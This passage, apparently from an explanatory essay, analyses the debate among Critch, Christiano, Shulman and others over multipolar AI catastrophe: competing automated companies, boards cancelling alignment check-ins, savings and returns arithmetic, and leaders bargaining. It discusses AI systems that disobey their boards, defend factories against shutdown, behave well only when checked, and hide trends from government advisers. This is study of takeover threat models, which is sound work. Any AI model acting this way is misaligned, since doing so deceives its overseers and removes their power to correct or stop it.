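- Why wouldn't an aligned chief executive sit down with the board and explain the situation? The outcome is a catastrophe by the aligned system's standards too, so it should want human help in avoiding it. The process might be invisible even to the AI systems taking part, but then Critch would need to explain why they can't see it.
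- What does the chief executive decide as its company stops benefiting people? It may have handed over to an unaligned successor, in which case Christiano agreed with Kosoy. Or it may fear that a company that helps people will lose to its rivals. Christiano then wanted to know what exactly it was trading off, and why it couldn't gather resources as its rivals do while letting the shareholders decide how to use them.
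- Why do the machines still get what they need? Somebody is building factories and supplying electricity while food and oxygen run out. An aligned system would put the same effort into food and oxygen.

The last question is the hardest for Critch to answer. One company might be unable to save the atmosphere, but a company that can build almost anything could presumably build sealed greenhouses for its own shareholders. Competition is a poor excuse for not even trying, unless building greenhouses for a few thousand people would make the company lose a significant part of its business.

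### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch thought Christiano was using "aligned" as a yes-or-no property. Critch uses the word for an amount of alignment, or for the process of increasing it, because he expects researchers to find ways to make systems more aligned but not ways to guarantee perfect alignment. He would have called the companies "imperfectly aligned", but was happy to say "misaligned" if Christiano preferred.

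He also thinks it is dangerous to treat a number very close to 1 as if it were exactly 1. However often you multiply 1 by itself, you get 1, but

$$0.9999^{1{,}000{,}000} = e^{1{,}000{,}000\,\ln 0.9999} \approx e^{-100.005} \approx 3.7\times10^{-44},$$

or about 4 in $10^{44}$. The product is already down to a half after roughly 6,900 multiplications.

Critch doesn't specify what the 0.9999 measures, but it is presumably the chance that each of a company's million decisions is acceptable. Multiplying these chances assumes that the decisions are independent. If instead one system in 10,000 had a flaw that spoiled everything it did, and the rest never erred, a randomly chosen system would have a 0.9999 chance of making one acceptable decision and the same chance of making a million in a row. Copies of the same software are likely to make the same mistakes, so the real chance of a flawless run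 should be somewhere between these two cases. Shared mistakes make a flawless run more likely, but they also mean that one flaw can affect many companies at once.

The calculation also treats a single bad decision as fatal. At Critch's rate, a million decisions would include about 100 bad ones. If somebody catches and repairs all but one in 10,000 of them, the chance that a given decision does lasting damage falls to one in 100 million, and the chance of making a million decisions without any lasting damage rises to about 99 per cent.

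Critch anticipated a reply along these lines and suggested that Christiano might believe a sufficiently well-aligned system will tend to become perfectly aligned, as a ball placed anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. A manager that is trying to help would want its owner to correct its mistakes. Critch doubts that a system can start very far from perfect alignment and still reach it. He also doubts that anyone can say how far is too far without knowing the social setting, including how hard the other parties bargain. His warning stands if nobody corrects the mistakes, and in his story companies stop correcting them under pressure.

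Another commenter suggested an example of how small misalignments could combine. Two AI systems each care 90 per cent about human values and 10 per cent about controlling resources. Each has learned to play its best response to the other, which leads them to compete so ruthlessly that the Earth becomes uninhabitable. The commenter gave no payoffs, but some invented ones show how this could happen. Suppose seizing resources gives a system 50 points of control and takes 5 of humanity's 100 points. The system gains 0.1 × 50 = 5 and loses 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so it seizes them. With two such systems humanity would lose only 10 points, but with twenty it would lose all 100.

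In this example, Critch and Christiano are each partly right. A little misalignment is enough to destroy everything once there are many systems, but a system that cared only about human values would never seize the resources. If the owners were instead the ones who cared 10 per cent about their own control, a perfectly aligned system would seize the resources on its owner's behalf, and each owner would lose 90 points' worth of what she values to gain at most 5. The systems would behave the same way in both cases, but in the second, misalignment would not be the cause.

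### A board that cancels its meetings

Critch then described the sort of decisions Christiano had asked for. A company's automated chief executive and its board hold regular *alignment check-ins*, at which the board corrects the system's understanding of what the board wants. The check-ins are slow and the company begins to fall behind, so the board tells the chief executive to act without check-ins more and more often. If the system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, the board answers with something like "Do it anyway; done is better than perfect."

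The chief executive obeys and makes more trade-offs that the board wishes were unnecessary. The other boards are doing the same, and each wishes the others would stop, but neither the boards nor their chief executives manage to reach a deal. Critch refers here to antitrust law, presumably because a court could treat an agreement among rivals to slow down as collusion. He calls the result a bargaining failure and admits that his post would have been clearer if he had used that term more often.

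This is also Critch's answer to the question about telling the board. By the time the situation is serious, the board has already let the chief executive move too fast for many such conversations. As for food and oxygen, he thinks companies will manage to bargain over simple objectives, such as production, but not over complicated ones, such as safeguarding human values, or ones that interfere with production, such as keeping humans alive. Two companies can easily write a contract for 10,000 tonnes of steel, but would find it much harder to write one that protects everything people care about. So alignment declines gradually, and each board accepts its own company's decline while wishing the others would stop theirs.

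If he had to use the language of alignment, Critch would say that the production web as a whole is misaligned with humanity, but that each part is aligned well enough with the people it deals with that they let it keep operating. He agreed that this requires people to set the bar for "well enough" too low.

Firms sometimes relax checks for competitive reasons. Before 2010, some American stockbrokers let high-speed traders send orders straight to the exchanges without first checking them for errors or excessive risk, because the checks slowed the traders down. The Securities and Exchange Commission then required every broker to make these checks. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also promised to announce any such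 change and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The brokers' checks were largely automatic, and OpenAI was only reserving a right, so neither case directly measures how often firms drop human review of AI work because competitors have. But both make the first half of Critch's story credible, because they show that a company can decide how careful to be based on what its rivals do, and can even plan to do so in advance. The brokers' problem also had a simple remedy, since a regulator could impose the same delay on all of them.

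### Is the obedient chief executive misaligned?

Christiano thought the AI systems in the production web were misaligned. He considered a system that keeps you happy with its decisions while drifting further from what you really want to be a central example of misalignment. He would expect this behavior if people made no progress on alignment and put the machine learning systems of the time in charge of companies. He compared it to someone who takes your belongings and won't give them back when you ask, unless you check up on them every day, which prevents them from acting quickly. He also considered someone misaligned if they behave well only when you can check, knowing that their other actions will lead to your death.

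He was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and even thought it too messy to capture in a single number. But he thought the systems in the story would score badly on any sensible scale, because they could serve their principals much better, know this, and don't care. He was also puzzled that Critch expected companies to solve single/single alignment because they have every incentive to, yet told a story in which shareholders get so little from the systems working for them.

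The answer depends on what the check-ins are for. An owner in the valley might meet her manager every month to tell it that she now wants to grow peppers instead of tomatoes. If she cancels those meetings, she gets too many tomatoes. But if the meetings are the only thing that stops the manager from selling her water, she loses the farm when she cancels them. Critch describes the first kind of meeting, in which the board helps a willing system understand its members better. However, a willing system would know without a meeting that the members don't want to suffocate.

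Several different things could happen after the board cancels the check-ins:

| What the chief executive does | Is it trying to do what the board wants? | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses what the board wants and sometimes gets it wrong | Yes | More check-ins |
| Does things it knows the board would forbid | No | Better alignment |
| Hands decisions to a faster system that does not care about the board | Yes, but its successor is not | A way to check the successor's motives |
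| Warns that the race will end badly, and carries on because the board insists | Yes | An agreement with the other boards |

Critch's reply mostly describes the first and last rows, and Christiano's response is about the second. An AI chief executive that warns the board and then obeys is aligned by Christiano's definition, even if the board comes to regret the order. Christiano's charge of misalignment is fair only if the system later uses its freedom in ways it knows the board would hate.

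The ending of the original story does seem to require AI systems that disobey their companies' boards. By then the factories are "well-defended" and people can't stop them. A company that still obeyed its board would not defend its factories against the board. Critch could reply that a board has little reason to close its own company while the others carry on, or while people rely on it for food. That would explain why the boards never give the order to close, but not why the order would fail. The machines stop obeying at some point between the cancelled meetings and the defended factories, but Critch doesn't describe how.

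### How much does a check-in cost?

Martin thought Critch and Christiano might disagree about this example because they imagined different check-ins. If a single team could do one successfully in a couple of days, he shared Critch's intuition that the system starts out only slightly misaligned. If a check-in took a large part of the human time and effort that went into training the system, he was much more sympathetic to Christiano's description.

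The length of a check-in is a rough guide to how much needs correcting, but not to the system's motives. In a two-day meeting, the owner might learn that the manager misunderstood her, or that it has been robbing her.

Martin's suggestion also creates a difficulty for Critch, because the pressure to drop check-ins is either weak or largely a result of poor alignment. A check-in that takes two days every three months takes up about 2 per cent of the year, and most of the company could presumably keep working in the meantime, so it isn't obvious that a board would have to give it up. If check-ins take much more time, the pressure to drop them is much stronger, but they take that time because the system needs so much correction.

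Critch's best reply is that when rivals negotiate a deal in minutes, a chief executive that waits two days for an answer may lose every important deal that comes up in those two days, even if such waits take up only 2 per cent of the year. How much business the company would lose is a separate question. But a board could avoid much of the delay by letting the chief executive make routine deals on its own and meeting only for decisions that are hard to reverse.

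### Whom was the company serving before?

Christiano had asked how the goal of benefiting shareholders disappears. Another commenter doubted that companies have this goal today. People widely hold that a company should maximise the value of its shares, and this can differ from benefiting the people who own them. The commenter gave three examples:

- A company raises its share price by doing something that poisons a shareholder or the society she lives in.
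- A company locks in its customers and then exploits them, and the shareholder is one of the customers.
- A company gains a little by destroying a competitor in which the shareholder also owns shares.

To put invented numbers on the third example, suppose she has $100 in each company and the first gains 10 per cent by driving the second out of business. The first company's board has done well, but her $200 is now worth $110. Diversified shareholders are often in this position because they own parts of many competing companies. The commenter called equating the two goals "potentially lethal", partly because it makes people complacent about whether companies serve human interests.

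Raising the share price is a better starting point for Critch's argument than "maximising production", because boards already give human chief executives that goal and could later give it to an AI system. But it doesn't show how aligned systems would cause extinction. A system trying to do what the board wants would realise that the board asked for a higher share price because it expected someone to be alive to enjoy it. A system that pursued the share price regardless of whether anyone survived would be misaligned in Christiano's sense, because it would have mistaken the instruction for its purpose.

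Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, imagines a case in which the owner of an AI system does get what he wants. Bob is deciding whether to buy a system that plans business strategy. His business will thrive if he buys it, and he will struggle otherwise. He suspects that if this sort of thing continues, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years. He probably doesn't hesitate, just as businesses use petrol vehicles even when the people running them expect climate change to be a massive catastrophe. The systems gradually accumulate resources and influence. Their real goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name, and they eventually spend all the resources in the universe on thriving twenty-first-century businesses.

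Grace uses the example to question the usual division of AI disasters into misuse, misalignment and accident. Bob chose the outcome knowingly, which sounds like misuse. The outcome satisfied the AI systems' values, which sounds like misalignment. The legislators or developers who left the decision to Bob may have done so by accident. She concludes that Bob and the AI chose the outcome together, at the expense of everyone else.

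*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* cites this as a case of short-sighted use of *aligned* systems, which do what their users want. But Grace explicitly calls the AI misaligned, and says the choice required both a misaligned AI and Bob's misuse of it. Critch's description fits Bob's lifetime, when the system gives him the successful business he paid for. But the system does so for its own reasons, which matters once Bob is dead and it still controls the resources. A system that was only trying to help Bob would have had no reason to fill the universe with businesses.

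Bob also differs from the boards in the production web, who dislike where they are going and will be among the victims. He prefers his bargain to a long and glorious human future in which his business does less well, and the harm falls on other people, most of whom haven't been born yet.

### Can a board order its way into a result it rejects?

Part of this dispute was about words. Critch accepted that the companies could be called "misaligned", and Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees and that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining. These concessions leave open whether boards that fully understood their situation, and whose chief executives always obeyed them, could still give orders that together lead to a result they all reject.

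In principle, the production web could use up the oxygen people need even if no AI system misled its board or disobeyed an order. Suppose that 1,000 equally large companies are using it up, and that at the current rate people have 1,000 days left. If one company stops, the rate falls by a thousandth and people gain about one day. A board that stops alone gives up its business to gain that one day, and may also lose the means to protect its own members in the meantime. All 1,000 boards would do better if they stopped together, but a board could understand all this and still tell its chief executive to carry on.

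This is a possible counterexample to the disputed claim if "competent" means only that people are well informed and in charge of their own systems, but it differs from Critch's original story. In his post, the boards can't tell whether their companies are serving people or appeasing them, and the companies end up beyond anyone's control. Here, the boards know exactly what is happening, and the companies could all shut down on the same afternoon. Christiano's objection holds against the original story, because secretive and disobedient machines are failing their owners in the ordinary way. In the version that survives his objection, the machines are honest and the boards know what is coming, so Critch would have to explain why carrying on is worth so much to each company, and why people who can see that they are going to die don't get their governments to stop every company at once.

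## How much does a competitor lose by continuing to serve people?

A board has little reason to carry on towards a disaster if its company would lose almost nothing by slowing down. Critch thinks it would lose a lot. In the comments on his post, he argued that those who use resources only to acquire more tend to outcompete those who also want something else, such as for people to have good relationships with their children. If this continues to the limit, everyone left in the economy reinvests everything, and Critch doesn't think humans could exist in such an economy.

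Christiano agreed about the direction but thought the pure accumulators would win "very, very slowly". In his example, the average owner saves and reinvests 99 per cent of her income, while you save only 95 per cent and spend the rest on living well. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he said, your share of it will have fallen by about half.

### Checking the arithmetic

Suppose everyone earns the same return $r$ on what they own and lives on that return alone. If you save a fraction $s$ of your income, your wealth grows at the rate $rs$, and after a time $t$ it is $e^{rst}$ times what it was. If the economy as a whole saves a fraction $S$, it grows by a factor of $G = e^{rSt}$. Your wealth has then grown by a factor of $G^{s/S}$, and your share of the economy has changed by a factor of

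$$\frac{G^{s/S}}{G} = G^{\,s/S-1}.$$

With Christiano's numbers, this is

$$10{,}000^{\,0.95/0.99-1} \approx 10{,}000^{-0.0404} \approx 0.69.$$

So your share falls by roughly a third, rather than the half that Christiano gave without showing his working. In this model, the economy would have to grow about 28 million-fold before your share halved. His argument still holds, because the true loss is smaller than the one he already called slow.

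The result depends heavily on how close you stay to the average, though. These are the figures for other savers after the same 10,000-fold growth, with everyone else still saving 99 per cent:

| You save | Your share, compared with the start | Your wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | 6,900 times |
| 90% | 43% | 4,300 times |
| 80% | 17% | 1,700 times |
| 50% | 1% | 105 times |
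| 25% | 0.1% | 10 times |

Christiano estimated that the world's savings rate was then about 25 per cent. If people kept saving at that rate while automated companies reinvested nearly everything, people would end up owning almost none of the economy, although they would be ten times richer than before. An economy takes about three centuries to grow 10,000-fold at 3 per cent a year, but a little over thirteen years if it doubles every year.

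### Needs that don't grow with the economy

People who always spend 5 per cent of their income spend thousands of times more by the end than at the start, which is more than anyone needs to stay alive. Christiano thinks that keeping people safe at their current quality of life takes quite little consumption.

Suppose you spend a fixed amount $c$ each year, starting with wealth $W_0$. Your wealth after a time $t$ is

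$$W(t) = \frac{c}{r} + \left(W_0 - \frac{c}{r}\right)e^{rt},$$

while a rival who starts with the same wealth and spends nothing has $W_0e^{rt}$. As time passes, the ratio between you settles at $1 - c/(rW_0)$. If your needs cost 5 per cent of your income at the start, you end up with 95 per cent of what your rival has, and you never fall any further behind. If you had instead kept spending 5 per cent of a growing income, you would be down to 63 per cent by the time your rival had grown 10,000-fold. The formula also has a harsher side. If your needs cost more than your income at the start, your wealth shrinks until it is gone.

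Christiano cited a more extreme version of this argument from Shulman's *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), in which two civilisations set out to colonise an empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy lives, and the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they can expand at nearly full speed and wait until the expansion is over to create happy lives.

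The Eudaimonians' probes must carry an instruction to switch over eventually, but a probe already needs vast amounts of data to navigate and build copies of itself. Shulman suggests that the extra instruction might increase that data by a billionth and slow the probe by a trillionth. In the time the Locusts travel 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year. Because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within a few billion light-years can ever be reached, so the race would end long before this handicap mattered, although it would decide the race in an endless universe. Error-correcting codes would make the probes very unlikely to lose the instruction as they copied themselves.

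One reader agreed but pointed out that the plan takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Someone replied that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. The plan also suits aims that can wait, but people have to eat in the meantime. For living people, the cost of keeping up is therefore the fixed amount $c$, which is small only for those who start with enough capital.

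### Wages, taxes and who owns the machines

Saving less than the rich doesn't make your share dwindle to nothing if you also earn a wage. In a model that the economist Luigi Pasinetti published in 1962, workers save part of their income and so come to own capital. Let $\omega$ be the ratio of total wages to total profits, and suppose that workers save a fraction $s_w$ of their income and pure owners save a larger fraction $s_o$. In the long run, the workers' share of all capital settles at

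$$\frac{s_w\,\omega}{s_o - s_w}.$$

If workers save 50 per cent, owners save 99 per cent, and wages are a fifth as large as profits, the workers' share is 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.49, or about 20 per cent. They keep that share however much the economy grows. Without wages, $\omega$ is zero and their share shrinks towards zero, as it does for the 50 per cent saver in the table.

Full automation would take those wages away. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) builds on Pasinetti by adding "artificial labour", a source of income that people can accumulate and that matters more as automation advances. The paper gives each source of income its own savings rate, so it can separate two ways automation affects the money available for investment. Automation raises output, and it changes whether income comes from people's work or from what they own.

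Christiano thought taxes typically move far more from high savers to low savers than the few per cent at issue in his example, and he wondered what had happened to those taxes in Critch's story. In Pasinetti's model, payments funded by a tax can replace wages. If a government took a sixth of all profits and paid it to people who no longer had jobs, the payments would equal a fifth of the profits left after tax, and those people would keep the same 20 per cent of capital.

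Christiano guessed that Critch was imagining low-tax countries outcompeting others, much as countries with loose regulations do in one version of the production web in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He thought this would happen even more slowly than low savers lose their share, and would matter much less than typical losses from war. A single war that took a third of your property would reduce your share about as much as the entire 10,000-fold growth in his example.

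Many people own too little for this reassurance to apply to them. According to the Federal Reserve, the poorer half of American households hold only about 1 per cent of the country's company shares and mutual funds. If their wages disappeared and nothing replaced them, their income would immediately fall short of their needs. People may also be unable to invest on equal terms. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* mentions work by Bond and Kremens (2023) on how differences in the financial obstacles people face affect the distribution of income as automation becomes nearly complete.

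So people could become destitute even if every company's AI system served its shareholders perfectly. This would be terrible, but in Critch's outcome the shareholders die too.

### An early lead

Critch accepted that a competitor loses very little in the long run by supporting humans. But he disagreed that the advantage from ignoring human values would be tiny early in a multipolar takeoff. He expected short-sighted power-seekers to get ahead quickly, because the people who created them would fail to strike a bargain with one another.

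Christiano asked what exactly the advantage was. He listed three possibilities, though he didn't think any of them was Critch's view:

- It may be easier to build a company that maximises its output of widgets than one that its shareholders really control. This would be a failure of single/single alignment.
- Power-seekers may save close to 100 per cent while everyone else saves 25, and competition between states may push taxes down.
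- Keeping the Earth habitable may become very expensive compared with the size of the economy. Christiano found no version of this plausible.

Critch replied with an example of two cultures, A and B, that both have transformative AI and both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture called A′ comes to care more about efficient business than about those values. The change is subtle enough that the leaders of A and B never meet to regulate it. A′ gradually dominates public debate in A and makes A more productive, perhaps by developing fully automated companies. By the time A is strong enough to threaten B, A's leaders have little power over A′, and B responds to the threat by letting a similar subculture, B′, develop. Each advantage is too small to alarm a regulator, but they add up. The people who gain power don't care whether humanity survives, and eventually they lose control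 too, willingly or through carelessness.

This example bears directly on the disputed claim because Critch specifies that the AI systems of A′ are aligned with the members of A′, so the dangerous aims are the members' own. But the leaders of A and B are not well informed, since they notice the change too late to act on it.

The savings calculation can't capture this example, because it gives everyone the same return. If you earn a return $r$ while the average owner earns $R$, your share changes by a factor of

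$$G^{\,rs/(RS)-1}.$$

Suppose you save as much as everyone else but earn a tenth less on what you invest. By the time everyone else's wealth has grown 10,000-fold, your share has fallen to $10{,}000^{-0.1}$, or 40 per cent, of what it was. If you earn half as much, it falls to 1 per cent. A company that waits for human approval, as in Critch's check-ins, could plausibly earn a lower return on everything it does. This seems to be the best way to put Critch's worry into numbers. The worry holds even if people aren't extravagant, provided the gap in returns is large and lasts, but he didn't estimate the gap's size or duration.

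Christiano couldn't see why there would be any gap. He argued that people who care about human flourishing can also invest to gain influence, and that B could give everyone a rapidly rising quality of life using only a small fraction of its initial wealth. Critch said this was getting to the crux. He replied that when B invests in gaining influence, the easiest way is often to invest in A′ or copy it. He added that A′ would also have a reason to trick B into thinking A′ won't take over.

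In the valley, an owner who can't match her neighbour's fully automated farm could buy a stake in it. She would earn the same return as her neighbour and could spend the dividends on her family. But her money would help the neighbour's farm expand, and unless her stake gave her a say in running it, the neighbour would control more and more of the pumps. Critch's answer explains how people who care only about power could come to run a growing share of the world, even though others still own much of it. Christiano accepted that A′ has an advantage once everyone is copying it or investing in it, but he still wanted to know why A′ had been better at gaining influence in the first place.

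### Do people who want the same thing have an edge?

Christiano suggested that Critch might instead have in mind an argument Wei Dai had made two years earlier, and Critch thought this was pretty likely. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) starts by asking why companies stop growing. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) Large companies can spread fixed costs over more sales, but as they hire more people, those people spend more and more effort monitoring one another and protecting their own interests, because their values differ. If every worker were an AI system aligned with the chief executive, almost all the costs of these differences would disappear, and the company could grow far larger.

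One of the savings comes from merging monopolies. Suppose one monopoly makes steel for 2 dollars a unit, and another turns each unit into a machine at no further cost. At a price of $P$ dollars, customers buy $12-P$ machines an hour. If each company maximises its own profit, steel sells for 7 dollars a unit and machines for 9.50, and the companies together earn 18.75 dollars an hour. A merged company would get its steel for 2 dollars a unit, sell machines for 7 dollars and earn 25 dollars an hour. Customers would also benefit from the lower price.

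Dai thinks a country might therefore put its whole productive economy under a single AGI, perhaps one that serves its supreme leader, and outcompete countries that refuse. But if several countries did this with equally capable systems, none would gain much on the others. The advantage also comes from having a single aim, whatever it is, so a country whose AI systems all served one generous leader would gain as much as one whose systems all served a tyrant. Critch argues that ordinary human cultures contain many competing aims, so they lose out to something as simple and uniform as maximising power.

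Critch also claimed that the parts of each culture in charge of production cooperate very well with one another, and together overwhelm the cultures that created them. Christiano tested this claim on the widget industries of the United States and China. For it to be true, the two industries would have to cooperate better with each other than the two countries do, for instance by sharing what they know about making widgets. But an American company that gave its knowledge away to Chinese companies would do worse than one that sold it, and competition would drive it out of business. The United States would also want the company to sell its knowledge for as much as possible. So Christiano saw no reason why widget makers should be especially generous to one another.

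The same problem arises for the monopolies. Dai's savings come from the merged company having a single aim, whereas the companies in the production web compete for profit and influence. Christiano expected each of them to charge the others whatever price earned it the most. Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. In the steel example, such a deal would be worth 6.25 dollars an hour to the two companies together, so they would have good reason to make it. But companies that faithfully served their shareholders would have the same reason, since the deal would bring their shareholders more money.

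Critch's last reply relied on a different mechanism. He argued that the parts of a company that are best at making deals with other companies will be those that competition has selected for speed and simplicity, and that these parts will care less about human existence than the company as a whole once did. They would gradually take over the company, though each step, taken alone, would look good for it. This argument no longer requires the two widget industries to share a goal, only that they can do business quickly. But it leaves open Christiano's earlier question of why the owners stop receiving the proceeds. This part of the exchange ended with Critch saying he would try to sort out the main confusions in a new post.

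### What each argument takes for granted

| | Is property secure? | Does everyone earn the same return? | What does it cost to look after people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's savings example | Yes | Yes | A few per cent of income |
| Shulman's colonists | Yes | Very nearly | Almost nothing until the expansion is over |
| Critch's two cultures | No, because A can threaten B | No, because A′ makes A more productive | Little in the long run, more at the start |
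| Dai's merged economy | Not specified | No, because a single aim makes a country more productive | Not specified |

People need equal returns to keep most of their share, but they can survive with a much smaller share as long as their property is secure. If they earned only half the average return throughout a 10,000-fold expansion, they would keep 1 per cent of their original share and still own 100 times as much as when they started. They could live very comfortably on that if nobody took it and the things they need stayed affordable.

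Land might not stay affordable, because nobody can make much more of it. If its price rose as fast as the economy grew, people with 1 per cent of their original share could buy only 1 per cent as much land as before, however cheap everything else had become. One of Shulman's readers raised a similar difficulty for his colonists, who might have to spend everything they had on defending what they had settled. Shulman thought the distances between stars would help, and that the colonists could at least use up their resources quickly before anyone arrived to take them.

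The conclusion that people would be all right therefore depends most on secure property, which is also the assumption that a falling share most undermines. An owner with a hundredth of her former share is rich, but her rivals can afford far larger armies. Christiano himself thought that this kind of competition would most obviously do harm through insecure property rights or through war between groups with different savings rates, and Critch agreed.

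## Would informed leaders stop the slide?

Governments normally keep property secure, and they can also close companies down. People's prospects in the production web therefore depend a good deal on whether the leaders of a few powerful states would step in while they still could. In the comments on Critch's post, Shulman argued that they would, provided their own AI systems were honest with them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

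1. A few states and companies hold much of the world's power, and AI and computing are even more concentrated than the economy as a whole.
2. These states already regulate companies, and even invade small countries, for reasons much less serious than human extinction.
3. If alignment works well enough that a leader's own AI system doesn't blatantly lie about a coming extermination, superintelligent advisers will warn the major powers that war or unregulated havens for AI would probably kill their leaders and everyone else.
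4. Leaders who expect to die have a strong motive to prevent it.
5. There are few enough of these leaders to strike a bargain, and they are powerful enough to pay a large price for safety and still stay ahead of smaller rivals.

Shulman concluded that reasonably effective alignment of each system with its own principal would eliminate "a supermajority of the risk". He sets a fairly low bar for alignment, requiring only that the system try to help its principal and not lie to or murder them. He still thinks competition is the main reason people would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

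### How few parties are there?

In 2021, Shulman put annual output at more than $20 trillion for the United States, more than $40 trillion for the United States with its NATO allies and Japan, more than $14 trillion for China, and more than $130 trillion for the world. On these figures, the American alliance and China together produced a little over 40 per cent of world output.

He probably understates his case, because his world figure seems to value goods in poor countries at the higher prices of rich ones, while his other figures use market exchange rates. At market rates, the World Bank puts world output in 2020 at about $85 trillion, which would make the two blocs' share nearly two thirds.

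Concentration matters most for the version of the production web where countries with loose rules attract the automated companies. In that story, stricter countries can only relax their rules or lose importance. In Shulman's account, major powers could also force the looser countries to adopt their rules. The major powers could refuse to sell them chips, for example, and he mentions only a couple of leading chip firms. Inside each country, advisers aligned with the government would help it detect and suppress any attempt by an AI company or its products to overthrow it.

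He allows one exception, which is that the situation could change if AI let tiny firms and countries match the superpowers in AI or in weapons of mass destruction before the superpowers could block it. This exception matters if Critch and Krueger are right that there will soon be strong incentives to copy any powerful system. Three thousand groups, each able to end the world, could not feasibly reach the kind of bargain that three governments could.

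### Critch's odds

Critch asked whether Shulman meant that American and Chinese cultures would not race to the bottom in giving up human control of AI, and if so, how confident he was. Shulman didn't give a percentage. He said the two countries might well wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, but that they likely wouldn't.

Critch saw at least a 10 per cent chance that, this century, two or more cultures would each gradually reduce their control over their technology, and the safety of what it does, until humanity involuntarily went extinct. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3 per cent at most. He had lowered both estimates significantly over the previous three years or so, because AI researchers had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

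So Critch considered the multipolar route at least three times as likely. But his 10 per cent covers races to the bottom whether or not the AI systems are aligned. Shulman pointed out that this figure might include a rebellion by software from more than one company or country, which he also considered a substantial possibility. One competitor might introduce rogue systems that win because they avoid the alignment tax, or an alignment failure might spread through software from one leading company.

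Critch's and Shulman's estimates therefore conflict less than they seem to. If alignment removed two thirds of Critch's 10 per cent risk, about 3.3 per cent would remain, slightly more than he gave to a unipolar takeover. Somebody could accept Shulman's "supermajority" and still think the remaining risk deserves a lot of attention.

Competition does not always lower standards, either. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* refers to work by policy researchers who found precedents for races to the top and to the middle, and who expected competition to work differently in different industries.

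### Would anyone call the meeting?

The leaders in Shulman's account must notice the danger before they can bargain over it. Critch's example of cultures A and B was partly a reply to this. In the example, the leaders never meet to regulate A's business-minded subculture because its rise is too subtle. Critch said this was contrary to Shulman's account.

A superintelligent adviser could detect a shift that is too subtle for officials to notice. A manager might not notice for years that an employee is stealing ten dollars a day, but an auditor who adds up the accounts will. The leaders of A would have advisers whose job is to add up small changes in the same way. For Critch's example to work, either the subculture's AI systems have to hide the trend from the leaders' systems, or the leaders have to hear the warning and do nothing.

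The first possibility is plausible, since a rich company may have better AI than the government that regulates it. The fast version of the production web story illustrates the second. In it, well-connected executives and government agencies with surveillance powers notice how much of the economy the automated brokers influence, and some officials become worried. But governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic, because the brokers appear to be doing good.

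An honest adviser would correct that impression by telling officials that the free houses lead to everyone's death. The officials would then have to take free houses away from voters based on a forecast that no voter can check. Critch's example is more convincing if the leaders know of the danger and fail to take this step than if they never learn of it.

### Leaders who know the risk and take it

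Shulman's concession about enormous risks concerns a case in which the humans are informed and their AI systems obey them. A small model shows how such a case could arise. Suppose a company will accept up to 5 percentage points of extra risk of a global catastrophe to keep up with its rivals, and its next release has a 6 per cent chance of causing one. If nobody else is taking any risk, the company will not go ahead with the release.

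Now suppose rivals have already created a risk $q$. The company's release adds only

$$0.06\,(1-q),$$

because it makes no difference in the cases where a rival would have caused the catastrophe anyway. If three careless rivals have each made a release with the same independent 6 per cent risk, then $q = 1-0.94^3 \approx 0.169$, and one more release adds about 4.98 points. That is just under the limit, so the company goes ahead, and every similar company after it has even less reason to refuse. With ten companies in all, the total risk is $1-0.94^{10}$, or about 46 per cent. All ten may wish that everyone had stopped.

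Honest advice doesn't prevent this outcome, since the company goes ahead because of the adviser's figures. But the model supports Shulman's point about small numbers. With only one careless rival, the release would add 5.64 points, and the company would still refuse. Two governments might do worse than two companies, though, if fear of military defeat led each to tolerate far more than 5 points.

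The argument from self-preservation is strongest when an adviser can tell a leader that a course of action will almost certainly kill her. It is much weaker when the adviser can only say that the next step makes her death slightly more likely.

### Honest advisers who are wrong

Jesse Clifton, who studies conflict and cooperation among AI systems, asked Shulman about a version of Critch's flash war that needs neither reckless leaders nor disloyal systems. It has four steps:

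- The leaders of each country delegate most military decisions to AI systems, which they wrongly believe are extremely competent at them.
- The systems, which mostly do try to serve their leaders, commit themselves to automatic retaliation. They tell the leaders about this and persuade them in good faith that it is the best strategy and won't lead to an existential catastrophe.
- Something triggers the commitments. The war moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they decide that their best chance is to keep delegating.
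- The systems bargain badly and remain unsure how determined the other side is. They fight on until humanity is extinct or civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery.

Shulman mainly found it implausible that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems, or would need to. He expected that AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction would not be awful at forecasting the risk of doing so. Failed bargaining could still lead to mutual destruction, but on average the outcome shouldn't be a great surprise, because the systems should have warned of it with calibrated forecasts. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten.

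Clifton was less sure. Leaders might see their systems outperform people in many other areas and wrongly infer that they must also be better at this one, and competition might make leaders too hasty to check. Leaders have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Even if leaders could take back control, they might not want to in the middle of a war, for fear of a decisive disadvantage. He also thought that if leaders do judge their systems correctly, this might be because researchers had already built good simulations of conflict and tools for inspecting how the systems reason about one another.

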